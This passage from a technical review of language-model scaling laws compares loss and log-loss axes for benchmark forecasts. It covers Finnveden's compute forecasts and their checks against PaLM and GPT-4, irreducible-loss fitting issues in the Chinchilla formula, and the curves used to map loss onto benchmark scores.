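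A line fitted to the logarithm of loss predicts a gain of about 9.4 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A line fitted to loss itself predicts 10.6 points for the first tenfold increase from a loss of 2.6, but an average of about 6.9 points per tenfold increase between losses of 1.8 and 1.4. The two fits differ much more in how much compute they predict a given score requires. Reaching 90% takes about 1,600 times the compute of the model that scores 60% according to the logarithmic fit, and about 130,000 times that model's compute according to the loss fit.

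Between the two original models, the two lines predict nearly the same scores. At a loss of 2.2, the line fitted on loss predicts 45.0% and the line fitted on the logarithm of loss predicts 43.6%. This 1.4-point difference is about the largest between the two models. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from random variation in which questions appear, so testing a third model in the middle would not settle which axis was right.

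### Evidence for an ordinary loss axis

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as loss itself fell, with a correlation of −0.93 and a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. They tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Because the models used different tokenisers, the researchers measured loss in bits per character instead of nats per token.

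These results don't rule out a logarithmic axis, because the range of losses was narrow. Among the 19 models with results for knowledge and common sense, the highest loss was 0.649 bits per character (Falcon-7B, with an average score of 47.9%) and the lowest was 0.527 (Llama-2-70B, with 63.1%). If we connect those two models with a straight line on a linear loss axis and another on a logarithmic one, the predicted scores never differ by more than about 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the fit's typical error of 1.9 points.

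The coding results covered a wider range, from 0.393 to 0.225 bits per character. Over that range the two lines would differ by up to about 3 points, but the typical error was also larger, at 4.0 points. So Huang and colleagues provide good evidence that scores track loss across very different models, but little evidence about whether to fit them against loss or its logarithm.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, challenged the straight-line fit for code. They tested models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. Before testing, they gave each model a little extra training so that badly formatted answers wouldn't lower its score. They reported a typical error of 0.115 for a straight-line fit and 0.057 for a logarithmic one.

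However, they took the logarithm of the score, not of the loss, so each equal drop in loss multiplies the score by the same factor. In the example above, where the score doubles between losses of 2.6 and 1.8, their equation gives 85% at a loss of 1.4 and passes 100% at about 1.2. The two errors are also on different scales, because one is in the score and the other in its logarithm. Scores are below 1, so converting the errors to the same scale would probably still favour the logarithmic version.

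The curve that Xuyang and colleagues fitted resembles Finnveden's axis in one respect: a drop of 0.1 nats is worth more when the loss is already low. They suggest that earlier researchers saw a straight line because they looked at only one end of a curve. That is plausible given the narrow range of losses in the 2024 data, but it supports only some kind of curve, not specifically the logarithm of loss.

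### What Finnveden predicted in 2020

Finnveden used his curves to estimate how much compute a scaled-up GPT-3 would need to get close to the maximum score on these benchmarks.

| Training compute relative to GPT-3 | Approximate cost at 2020 prices | Finnveden's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | $100 million | He would be somewhat surprised if this was enough |
| 1,000 times | $1 billion | At least about this much would be necessary |
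| 10,000 times | $10 billion | This might be enough |
| 100,000 to 1 million times | $100 billion to $1 trillion | More likely than not to be enough |

After allowing for better software and for possible problems such as a shortage of text, he reduced the last estimate to about $10–100 billion. He thought cheaper hardware could bring the cost down to $1–10 billion within five to ten years. He estimated that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held slightly more than a trillion tokens, and that developers could find at least ten times as much text elsewhere if they had enough reason to.

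*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* also forecast what a model with near-maximum scores could do. Finnveden thought it would be more than good enough to automate customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, but doubted that it could automate most economic activity. He expected it to remain much worse than people at many important tasks. None of the benchmarks tests the limits of human ability, so even a perfect score would not be direct evidence of superhuman performance.

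He compared the result with a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the size of a transformative AI model partly from the amount of computation in the human brain. Her median estimate was close to the size at which his benchmark curves approached the maximum. He treated this as some evidence that her estimate was about right.

The predictions depended on extending the curves a long way. Finnveden warned that they became much less reliable with distance, and that the distant predictions were the important ones, because he thought the next hundredfold increase in compute was unlikely to be enough for many of the benchmarks.

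### Checks against PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

The first check came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, or about eight times GPT-3's compute. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022) added PaLM's scores to Finnveden's earlier chart without refitting the curves.

The average score was right on trend, and so were common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. SuperGLUE was above trend, while question answering, sentence completion and the Winograd tests (working out which person or thing a pronoun refers to) were below it. ANLI improved a lot, but Finnveden thought this wasn't very surprising if scores follow an S-shaped curve.

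Finnveden gave the average little importance because the benchmarks were weighted arbitrarily. PaLM's developers claimed to have improved their training methods in the two years since GPT-3. A model trained with better methods should beat a trend that reflects only scale, so he thought PaLM was arguably below trend after allowing for the improvements.

PaLM's position on the horizontal axis was also a problem. Google hadn't published a comparable loss, so Finnveden estimated it from the number of parameters and tokens. Kaplan's joint law gives about 1.52 nats. But the GPT-3 points used measured losses, and the largest GPT-3 model had a slightly higher loss than the law predicted. If PaLM's loss was also higher than predicted, the chart understated how good its scores were for its loss.

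In 2023 Finnveden wrote a second follow-up to *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, adding scores from PaLM-2 and GPT-4. He also switched to an estimate of reducible loss based on the Chinchilla formula, and this switch made predicted progress faster even before he added the new scores.

Google hadn't disclosed PaLM-2's size, so he relied on a leak reported by CNBC, which gave 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. Google had published one-shot scores, where the model sees only one solved example, so he used one-shot scores for the older models too. The pattern was much the same as for PaLM. Because he was unsure how the model was trained, he considered a range of 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the compute an efficiently trained model of equal quality would have needed. The average trend passed between the two ends of that range, so he couldn't tell from the scores which end was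 closer to the truth.

He had even less data for GPT-4. OpenAI had published results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in his earlier charts, and he took the model's training compute, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, challenge set | School science questions | Above |
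| HellaSwag | Likely continuations of everyday events | On trend |
| WinoGrande | Which person or thing a pronoun refers to | Below |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | Below |

The average was again on trend. Finnveden had expected GPT-4 to do better than its compute alone would suggest, because of improved methods and fine-tuning, so he thought the result might be slightly below trend. He also called this a very noisy extrapolation from four benchmarks that models had almost solved. In a comment, he estimated from the chart of GPT-3 and PaLM scores that reaching an average of 90% would take about ten times as much compute, and 95% about a thousand times as much.

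The checks give moderate support to the overall forecast, but they are weak evidence for the logarithmic axis. Average scores stayed close to the curves up to roughly 60 times GPT-3's compute, though individual benchmarks missed in both directions. In the two-model example, the forecast at 60 times more compute is about 77% on the logarithmic axis and 73% on the loss axis. That 4-point difference is too small to detect reliably with four noisy benchmarks and an estimated position on the horizontal axis. Finnveden also never ran the same checks with an ordinary loss axis, so there is no direct comparison.

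### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

We can no longer learn much about the strongest models from these benchmarks. Finnveden warned in 2022 that nearly solved tests could provide only limited information, and recommended harder ones such as MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. By 2024, Huang and colleagues had found that average accuracy on HellaSwag was above 80%, which they thought was already blurring the differences between models.

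Epoch AI combines 59 benchmarks into an index of AI capabilities. The index still includes HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC, ANLI, SuperGLUE and several other tests from the GPT-3 paper, but not DROP. Epoch AI takes the scores for these tests from developers, as it now does for MMLU and a difficult subset of BIG-bench. It runs its own evaluations on newer tests, such as the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath. It normalises the scores much as Finnveden did, with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that have a known rate of faulty questions.

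Recent figures for the top of the range are less reliable. The *HellaSwag* page on LLM Reference, a website that collects scores, puts the best models above 95%, but its highest entry, 99.1%, comes from a test Cloudflare ran internally. The AI tool directory There's An AI For That labels DROP as saturated.

Near-maximum scores alone don't confirm the 2020 forecast. Finnveden estimated how much compute a scaled-up GPT-3 would need, but developers have since also changed their training data, model designs and fine-tuning. Testing the forecast would require the loss or training compute of the top-scoring models, and even then, scores near the maximum would be little help in estimating the slope of the curve at lower scores.

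The older benchmarks remain useful for small models. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, compares them with other small open models before fine-tuning. Scores ranged from 38% to 60% on the ARC challenge set and from 61% to 71% on WinoGrande. WinoGrande questions have two options, so correcting for guessing lowers its range to about 0.23 to 0.42. Scores at this scale still have plenty of room to rise, and researchers can afford to train a whole series of models and measure each one's loss.

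## The loss that scaling cannot remove

Kaplan's compute law has no irreducible term, so its predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. It predicts a loss of 1 nat at 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days and half a nat at a million times that compute. Text isn't predictable enough for losses to keep falling like this, so total loss must stop following a power law at some scale.

If the loss has a floor, E, the reducible loss can keep falling as a power law, and its logarithm follows a straight line, as in the Chinchilla formula:

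ln(L − E) = ln k − a ln C

The logarithm of total loss, ln(E + kC^(−a)), follows a curve that flattens as it approaches ln E.

### A worked example

Suppose the floor is 1.69 nats, and the reducible loss starts at 0.60 nats and falls with compute as C^(−0.154), using the exponent derived earlier from the Chinchilla formula.

| Relative compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | ln(L − E) | ln L | Apparent exponent of total loss since the previous row |
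|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.29 | −0.51 | 0.829 | |
| 10 | 0.42 | 2.11 | −0.87 | 0.747 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.99 | −1.22 | 0.686 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 1.90 | −1.57 | 0.640 | 0.020 |

Every tenfold increase in compute lowers ln(L − E) by the same 0.355, but the drops in ln L shrink from 0.081 to 0.061 to 0.045. A straight line through the first two models' total losses on logarithmic axes would give losses of 1.95, 1.79 and 1.65 for the next three tenfold increases, the last of which is below the floor E.

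The bend affects benchmark forecasts too. Suppose the first tenfold increase raised a score by 10 points. The next two increases add 7.5 and 5.6 points if the score is linear in ln L, but 10 points each if it is linear in ln(L − E).

### Finnveden's answer to the bend

Finnveden expected benchmark trends to continue in compute after the loss trend bends, which fits a point he made in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. Reducible loss follows power laws in data, model size and compute, so the logarithms of all four are linearly related and can label the same axis. He applied the same idea to benchmarks, where some errors are also unavoidable. If the avoidable errors follow a power law in reducible loss, they also follow one in compute. In the example above, avoidable errors proportional to the square of the reducible loss would roughly halve with every tenfold increase in compute.

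This position is coherent, but it assumes that progress on benchmarks follows compute rather than total loss. Loss measurements alone can't show whether that is true. As long as the text and the floor stay the same, total loss and reducible loss differ by a constant, so they predict scores equally well if the forecaster can choose any curve. But a trend that is straight against the logarithm of one is curved against the logarithm of the other, so extending a straight line gives different forecasts depending on which loss the forecaster uses.

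### The 2023 conversion to reducible loss

For his 2023 update, Finnveden calculated reducible loss with the published Chinchilla constants:

reducible loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For PaLM, Finnveden entered the numbers of parameters and tokens into the Chinchilla formula, which gives a reducible loss of 0.23 nats. He used a different method for the GPT-3 models. The small ones were trained on extra text, which would have considerably lowered the losses the formula predicted for them, and he doubted that OpenAI had used the right training settings for them to benefit from it. He instead started from each model's published loss, used Kaplan's joint law to find the fewest parameters and tokens that would reach that loss, and entered those numbers into the Chinchilla formula.

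This assumes that Kaplan's joint law is accurate for models trained the way OpenAI trained them, and that the OpenAI and Chinchilla teams were about equally good at training models when they split compute as Kaplan recommended.

Finnveden compared the results with those from entering the GPT-3 models' actual sizes and token counts. He expressed both as the compute that a Chinchilla-optimal model of the same quality would need. The two methods agreed at around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, but differed by a factor of about 4 for the smallest models and about 1.6 for GPT-3 itself. A factor of 4 is 0.6 orders of magnitude on the horizontal axis, which is enough to change the slope of a fitted line.

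The conversion doesn't use the irreducible loss directly, because the formula gives the reducible part from parameters and tokens alone. The positions on the axis are therefore calculated rather than measured. PaLM's position depends only on its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, so it would be the same if Google had trained the model unusually well or badly.

### Why floors from different studies are not comparable

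Finnveden couldn't have subtracted Hoffmann's irreducible loss of 1.69 nats from OpenAI's losses instead. Kaplan's joint law gives GPT-3 a loss of 1.66 nats, so its reducible loss would be negative and have no real logarithm. Hoffmann's team used a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, smaller than Kaplan's, and trained on different text, so the lower figure doesn't mean that GPT-3 predicted text better than is possible.

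The floor in nats per token depends on the tokeniser. If the best possible predictor has a loss of 0.5 nats per character on some text, the floor is 2.0 nats per token when tokens average four characters and 1.5 when they average three. A floor of 1.69 nats per token therefore can't be compared directly with an estimate of the entropy of English per character. It equals 0.61 bits per character if tokens average four characters, and 0.81 if they average three. Even per character, the floor depends on the kind of text.

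The fitted floor can also depend on the training method. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) trained small models on the same web text with two methods, and their own loss formula gave a floor of 1.12 for one and 0.45 for the other. The entropy of a text doesn't depend on how a model is trained, so this difference is hard to reconcile with Hoffmann and colleagues' view that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text. Li and Maddison instead describe the floor as the best loss that a family of models can achieve. It is safer to treat a fitted floor as a constant that helps a curve fit one series of models than as a measurement of language.

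### Estimating the floor

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the floor together with the other four constants in their formula. They used an optimiser, a program that adjusted the constants step by step to reduce the error in the predicted losses. For each run, the error was the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so a 1% miss counted equally at high and low losses.

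They combined these errors using the Huber measure, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones. They set the boundary between small and large errors at 0.001, or about 0.002 nats at a loss of 2. A run that misses by 10% counts about ten times as much as one that misses by 1%, whereas with squared errors it would count a hundred times as much. This keeps a few failed runs from distorting the curve. Because the optimiser can get stuck on a poor solution, they ran it from each of 4,500 combinations of starting constants in a grid and kept the best result.

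A simpler method is to guess the floor, subtract it from every loss, take logarithms and fit a straight line by ordinary regression. In the worked example, the correct floor gives three equal drops of 0.355. A guess of 1.60 gives drops of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26, and a guess of 1.80 gives 0.46, 0.52 and 0.65. A researcher could try several floors and keep the one that gives the straightest line.

With real data, random variation in the losses makes this much harder. An error of 0.01 nats in a measured loss shifts ln(L − E) by 0.017 when the reducible loss is 0.60, but by about 0.05 when it is 0.21. Ordinary regression weights both points equally, although the second is less precise. Hoffmann's team used the logarithm of total loss, where the same error shifts the points by 0.004 and 0.005.

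*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, advises against taking logarithms and then using linear regression, because this exaggerates errors at small values. Many of the surveyed papers used this method.

### How errors in the floor affect forecasts

If the true irreducible loss is 1.69 nats and a forecaster uses 1.74, they will underestimate every reducible loss by 0.05 nats. This error is proportionally larger when the reducible loss is smaller.

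| Total loss | True reducible loss | Estimate with a floor of 1.74 | Error | Equivalent error in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.29 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 8% | 1.8 times |
| 2.11 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 12% | 2.3 times |
| 1.99 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 17% | 3.3 times |
| 1.90 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 24% | 6.0 times |

The last column shows how much extra compute would lower the true reducible loss by the same percentage. At a total loss of 1.90, the forecaster would place the model as if it had six times the compute.

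The effect on a benchmark forecast depends on where the new model's loss comes from. Suppose the four models in the example score 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and the forecaster wants to predict the score of a new model with 1,000 times the compute of the largest. If the score keeps rising by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the new model will score 90%. Its true loss is 1.76 nats. The table shows the forecasts from straight lines fitted with three different floors.

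| Assumed floor | Fitted compute exponent | Predicted loss | Score predicted from compute | Score predicted from the measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 0.134 | 1.74 | 90% | 84% |
| 1.69 | 0.154 | 1.76 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.74 | 0.181 | 1.79 | 90% | 108% |

When the forecaster predicts the loss from compute and then the score from that loss, the error in the floor almost cancels out, because it distorts the two lines in opposite ways. When the forecaster uses the new model's measured loss, the error remains, and a floor only 0.05 nats too high leads to an impossible score. Finnveden's position that trends continue in compute is therefore less sensitive to the floor than a forecast that starts from a measured loss, but it still assumes that each tenfold increase in compute produces the same gain.

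### How well is the Chinchilla floor known?

An error of 0.05 nats is realistic. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. Their standard error was 0.03.

The chart they took their data from showed each model's loss only as a colour, on a scale of 256 shades, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01 nats. They recovered 245 points and left out five with unusually high losses, all from models trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Including those five raised the floor by 0.07 nats, to 1.89 (standard error 0.044).

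The team found two reasons why the original constants fitted the data badly:

- **Rounding:** The published paper gave β as 0.28, but a comment in its source files gave 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term about 13% too large.
- **Stopping too early:** Hoffmann's team averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. The numbers were then so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit. The original researchers confirmed this.

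Finnveden's 2023 conversion used the rounded constants, which give PaLM a reducible loss of 0.234 nats, compared with 0.211 for the more precise ones. But rounding raises the data term by a similar percentage for all the models, from 11% at a billion tokens to 14% at PaLM's 780 billion. On a logarithmic axis, this mostly shifts the points sideways by about the same amount, so it has little effect on the trend.

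Stopping too early had more serious effects. The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted constants give about 20, which matches Hoffmann's other two methods and Chinchilla itself. The refitted constants also raise the compute exponent for reducible loss from about 0.155 to 0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the reducible loss instead of 30%.

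Early stopping also made the original fit look far too certain. Hoffmann's team reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Researchers usually get such a range by refitting the formula to many random resamples of their runs and measuring how much the answer varies. If the optimiser barely moves from its starting point each time, the answers barely vary. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the exponent at 0.51, with an 80% range about 0.05 wide. They calculated that the original precision would require around 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

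*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reported errors in how the first version of the replication had extracted its data. A later extraction from the same chart, described in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), still supports the main criticism. It gave an exponent of about 0.50 and a range about 0.045 wide. Starting every refit from the same finished solution reproduced the original narrow range. The new extraction confirms that the exponent is uncertain, but it isn't a separate check on the floor.

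When Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the parameter counts in their 2025 tests, both the exponent and the floor changed. Shifting every model's count by up to about 40 million parameters in either direction gave floors from 1.57 to 1.90 nats, even though the losses were the same. They call this rise of about 21% gentle, but it is a big change for a forecaster who needs reducible loss. A total loss of 1.95 nats is 0.385 above the lower floor and only 0.053 above the higher one.

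Those are extreme distortions, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters. But leaving out the embeddings would remove about 16 million parameters, or 39%, from that model and only about 1% from the largest. The floor stayed stable when all the parameter counts were multiplied by the same number, and stretching the differences between small and large models caused no clear trend in the floor.

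### Other choices in the fit

Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a numerical scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided analysis code. Kaplan's paper is among those that don't specify the fitting method. Most of the papers that reported their number of data points had fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

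Li and colleagues also tested how much these choices matter, using the reconstructed Chinchilla data, an existing set of models from another team and models they trained themselves:

- **Starting point:** On the Chinchilla data, starting the optimiser from Hoffmann's published constants led to almost the same constants again. Searching the full grid of 4,500 starting points found a better fit.
- **Error measure:** Replacing the Huber measure with squared or absolute errors changed the results less than many other choices did, but the recommended model sizes still varied widely.
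- **Range of models:** Fitting only models with up to about 100 million parameters caused a major shift in the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters.
- **Range of ratios:** When they kept only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fit put the best ratio for large budgets below 18. When they kept only models with at least 22, it put the best ratio above 22.

The first result shows that when someone checks a published law by refitting it from the published constants, the new fit may agree with those constants simply because the optimiser hasn't moved far.

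The range of tokens-per-parameter ratios determines whether the fit can separate the effect of parameters from the effect of data. If every model has the same ratio, both terms in the formula shrink as the model grows, and if α and β are nearly equal, they shrink at nearly the same rate. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that the variance of the fitted constant A then has a lower bound roughly proportional to 1/(α − β)². The difference between the exponents is 0.054 in Hoffmann's fit and 0.018 in Besiroglu's, so, other things being equal, the minimum standard error of A would be about three times as large with Besiroglu's exponents. This matters less to a forecaster whose next model will have the same ratio as the earlier ones, because that forecaster needs only the sum of the two terms.

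### Predicting models outside the fit

A formula can fit existing models well and still predict larger ones badly. Li and Maddison tested this by fitting the Chinchilla formula to Hoffmann's reconstructed data. When they used all the runs with fixed compute budgets, the curve matched the losses well, including at the largest budgets. They then fitted only the low-compute runs and predicted the larger ones, which used up to fifty times as much compute as any run in the fit. These predictions were noticeably worse.

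They also trained their own models and compared the Chinchilla formula with a new one, the Noisy Quadratic System. The new formula treats training as a series of noisy steps towards the lowest point of a simple curved surface, and it takes account of batch size as well as model size and training length. The square roots of their mean squared errors give these typical errors in predicted loss:

| Compute gap | Chinchilla formula, models in the fit | Chinchilla formula, larger models | Noisy Quadratic System, larger models |
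|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | Under 1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| 64 times | 1.7% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| 1,024 times | 1.4% | 9.5% | 4.7% |

The sixfold test used a different model design and dataset from the other two, so the rows don't form a single trend. Li and Maddison found that, in their main series of models, the Chinchilla formula predicted about as well as their own up to a gap of about 20-fold, and quickly got worse beyond that.

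Gadre and colleagues did much better with a similar formula, predicting losses to within 0.7% across a roughly 300-fold gap. Part of the difference is probably due to the size of the experiments. The largest run used for the fit in the 1,024-fold test took only 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, while Gadre's small runs totalled 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The test also covered a range of model sizes at each budget, including inefficient ones, while Gadre's team predicted the losses of two models.

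A moderate error in total loss can be large compared with the reducible part. At a loss of 2 nats, a 6.8% error is about 0.14 nats. With Besiroglu's constants, Chinchilla's entire reducible loss is 0.16 nats.

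## The curve from loss to benchmark score

Finnveden fitted straight lines to most of his benchmark categories, but he trusted S-shaped curves more. A normalised score can't stay far below 0 or rise above 1, but a sloping line eventually passes both limits. Models that are only guessing score about 0 whether their loss is high or very high, so the true curve is flat at the bottom. Near the top, few wrong answers remain to correct, so the curve flattens again and can be nearly straight only in the middle.

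Forecasters mostly have data from the bottom and middle of the curve but want to predict the top. The formula they choose determines how quickly the last errors disappear in their forecast.

### The logistic curve

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic curve. With the logarithm of reducible loss on the horizontal axis, its equation is

s = 1 / (1 + (R/R₀)^k)

Here s is the normalised score, R is the reducible loss, R₀ is the reducible loss at which the score is 0.5, and k sets the steepness. The equation is easier to follow in terms of odds, meaning the score divided by the remaining error:

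s/(1 − s) = (R₀/R)^k

Halving the reducible loss R always multiplies the odds by 2^k. If R falls with compute as C^(−a), the odds grow as C^(ak), so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies them by 10^(ak).

The remaining error is

1 − s = (R/R₀)^k / (1 + (R/R₀)^k)

Once R is well below R₀, the denominator is close to 1, which leaves

1 − s ≈ (R/R₀)^k

This is a power law in reducible loss, and therefore also in compute, with an exponent of ak.

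The table below continues the earlier example, in which reducible loss starts at 0.60 nats and falls as C^(−0.154). With k = 3.1 and R₀ = 0.295, the odds triple each time compute increases tenfold.

| Relative compute | Reducible loss | Odds | Score | Remaining error | Error compared with previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1/9 | 10% | 90% | |
| 10 | 0.42 | 1/3 | 25% | 75% | 83% |
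| 100 | 0.30 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 3 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 9 | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 27 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 81 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 34% |

A straight line fitted only to the scores of 25%, 50% and 75% passes through all three, rising 25 points for each tenfold increase in compute. It reaches 100% at a relative compute of 10,000 and 125% at the next step, and it gives 0% for the first model instead of 10%. In the last column, the ratio of each error to the previous one approaches a third, as expected from the power law.

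Finnveden used this property to defend his S-shaped curves. He saw some evidence that errors typically fall as power laws in compute, data and model size, which is consistent with the top of an S-curve. But other curves have the same kind of tail, so this evidence doesn't favor the logistic curve over them.

The logistic curve is also symmetrical, which is a strong assumption. Near the bottom, the score is roughly (R₀/R)^k, and by symmetry the same k determines how fast errors disappear near the top. If the last questions on a benchmark are hard for a different reason from the rest, data from the lower half of the curve will give the wrong forecast for the top.

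If the curve uses total loss L instead of R, the predicted score levels off below 1, because total loss can't fall below its floor. In the example, where the floor is 1.69 nats, a logistic curve in the logarithm of total loss with the same midpoint and the same slope at that point would level off at about 97%.

### Curves in the loss itself

Several research teams fit scores against loss without taking its logarithm. Gadre and colleagues, whose loss forecasts for over-trained models appeared earlier, related loss to the average error on a set of benchmarks:

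error = ε − b e^(−γL)

A model with a very high loss has an error of ε. Each one-nat drop in loss multiplies the gap between ε and the model's error by e^γ. Since e^L is the perplexity, the gap is also a power law in perplexity. If ε is 1, the gap equals the score, and the formula reduces to the one Xuyang and colleagues used for code, where the score grows by a fixed factor per nat.

This curve gets steeper as the loss falls, and its formula doesn't cap the score at 1. The score levels off as compute grows only because the loss does. At the irreducible loss E, the error is ε − b e^(−γE), which could be well above zero or, if the constants are badly fitted, below it. When the loss is just above E, the gap between the error and its limit is nearly proportional to R, so it shrinks as a power law in compute. This is also true of the logistic curve, but here the exponent is the loss's own, a.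 In the running example, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap, compared with about two thirds under the logistic curve.

Gadre and colleagues tested the formula on the 17 of 46 benchmark tasks where at least one model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. They fitted the two stages, compute to loss and loss to error, on six small models, then predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. This model took about 20 times as much compute as the six combined. The forecast missed by 0.05%, 0.14% or 2.94% of the true error, depending on the training dataset.

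Forecasts for single benchmarks were much less accurate than those for the average, with relative errors of 5% to 29% on ARC-Easy and 26% to 82% on HellaSwag. If a model got 30% of the questions wrong, a relative error of 80% would mean a forecast of 54% or 6%. Errors in opposite directions evidently cancelled in the average, which gives some support to Finnveden's hope that small deviations would average out.

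The good averages also depended on including one fairly large model, with 1.4 billion parameters, in the fit. Without it, the 0.05% error rose to 10.6%. The models for this forecast took roughly 11 times as much compute as those for the loss forecast alone.

### Loss on the correct answer

Much of general text is unrelated to a given benchmark, so other forecasters measure the loss only on the benchmark's correct answers. Meta did this for Llama 3, its 2024 family of models. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta first related training compute to the loss on the correct option, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

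Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used the same two stages with a "ladder" of small models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, write the two stages as

L = αC^(−β) + γ

score = p / (1 + e^(−q(L − L₀))) + r

Here L is the loss on the correct answers, and q is negative because the score rises as loss falls. The constants p and r let the curve start at the chance level and end below 100%. Each benchmark has seven constants in total. Truong and colleagues warn that the second stage is sensitive to the optimiser's starting point and settings.

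In this formula, once the score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a fixed drop in loss multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. In the logistic curve in ln R, a fixed percentage drop in reducible loss has that effect. The two curves are hard to tell apart over a narrow range, but they differ as compute grows without limit. L then approaches γ, and the score in the first formula approaches its value at L = γ, which is below that curve's upper limit of p + r.

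This measure of loss has two problems. A model answers a multiple-choice question by ranking the options, so it can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still get the question wrong if a wrong option has a higher probability. Krajewski and colleagues add that the method is hard to apply to tasks without a list of options, such as writing code.

### Power laws in the logarithm of the score

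A third group of formulas takes the logarithm of the score instead of the loss. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The pass rate is the chance that the model solves a given problem.

Averaging pass rates before taking the logarithm gives a different result from averaging after. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. The average of the two negative logarithms is 2.36, but the negative logarithm of the average pass rate is 0.79. Averaging the logarithms gives much more weight to problems that the model rarely solves, and a problem with a pass rate of zero would make the average infinite.

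Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, took the logarithm of the average pass rate instead. (This is a separate paper from their check of the Chinchilla formula.) Their compute law is

−ln(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

They tested it on Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using 128 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 128 from MATH (competition mathematics). They counted a problem as solved if at least one of n attempts was right, and fitted the constants separately for each n.

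On GSM8K, increasing the number of attempts per problem from one to 10,000 raised the exponent α from 0.12 to 0.38 and lowered the floor E₀ from about 2 to 0. A floor of 2 means that with one attempt, no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above e^(−2), or about 14%. Krajewski and colleagues' largest models scored nearly 60% on GSM8K with a similar amount of compute, after training on data that included mathematical reasoning, so this limit can't be a property of the benchmark. Like the fitted floor in the loss, E₀ may hold only for one family of models.

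Schaeffer and colleagues then predicted the pass rate of the model that used the most compute from models that used less. For one or 100 attempts, the forecast was reliable only if the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With such a model included, the error levelled off at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 5%, an error of that size puts the forecast between 3.7% and 6.7%.

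They also tried predicting pass rates from the probability G that a model gives to the benchmark's own worked solutions:

−ln(pass rate) = ξ + K(−ln G)^κ

Since −ln G is a kind of loss, this formula has a logarithmic loss axis. Apart from the floor ξ, it becomes a straight line when both sides are on logarithmic scales. On GSM8K, the fitted constants were already stable when the fit included only models that used about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The compute law's constants became stable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the target's compute. On MATH, however, the exponent κ was stable over only about a hundredfold range, and the forecasts were about as accurate as those of the compute law. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't compare the formula with one that uses −ln G on an ordinary axis, so their results show that the logarithmic version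 works, but not that it works better.

Krajewski and colleagues used the simplest formula in this group. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, their law is

−ln Q = A/C^α

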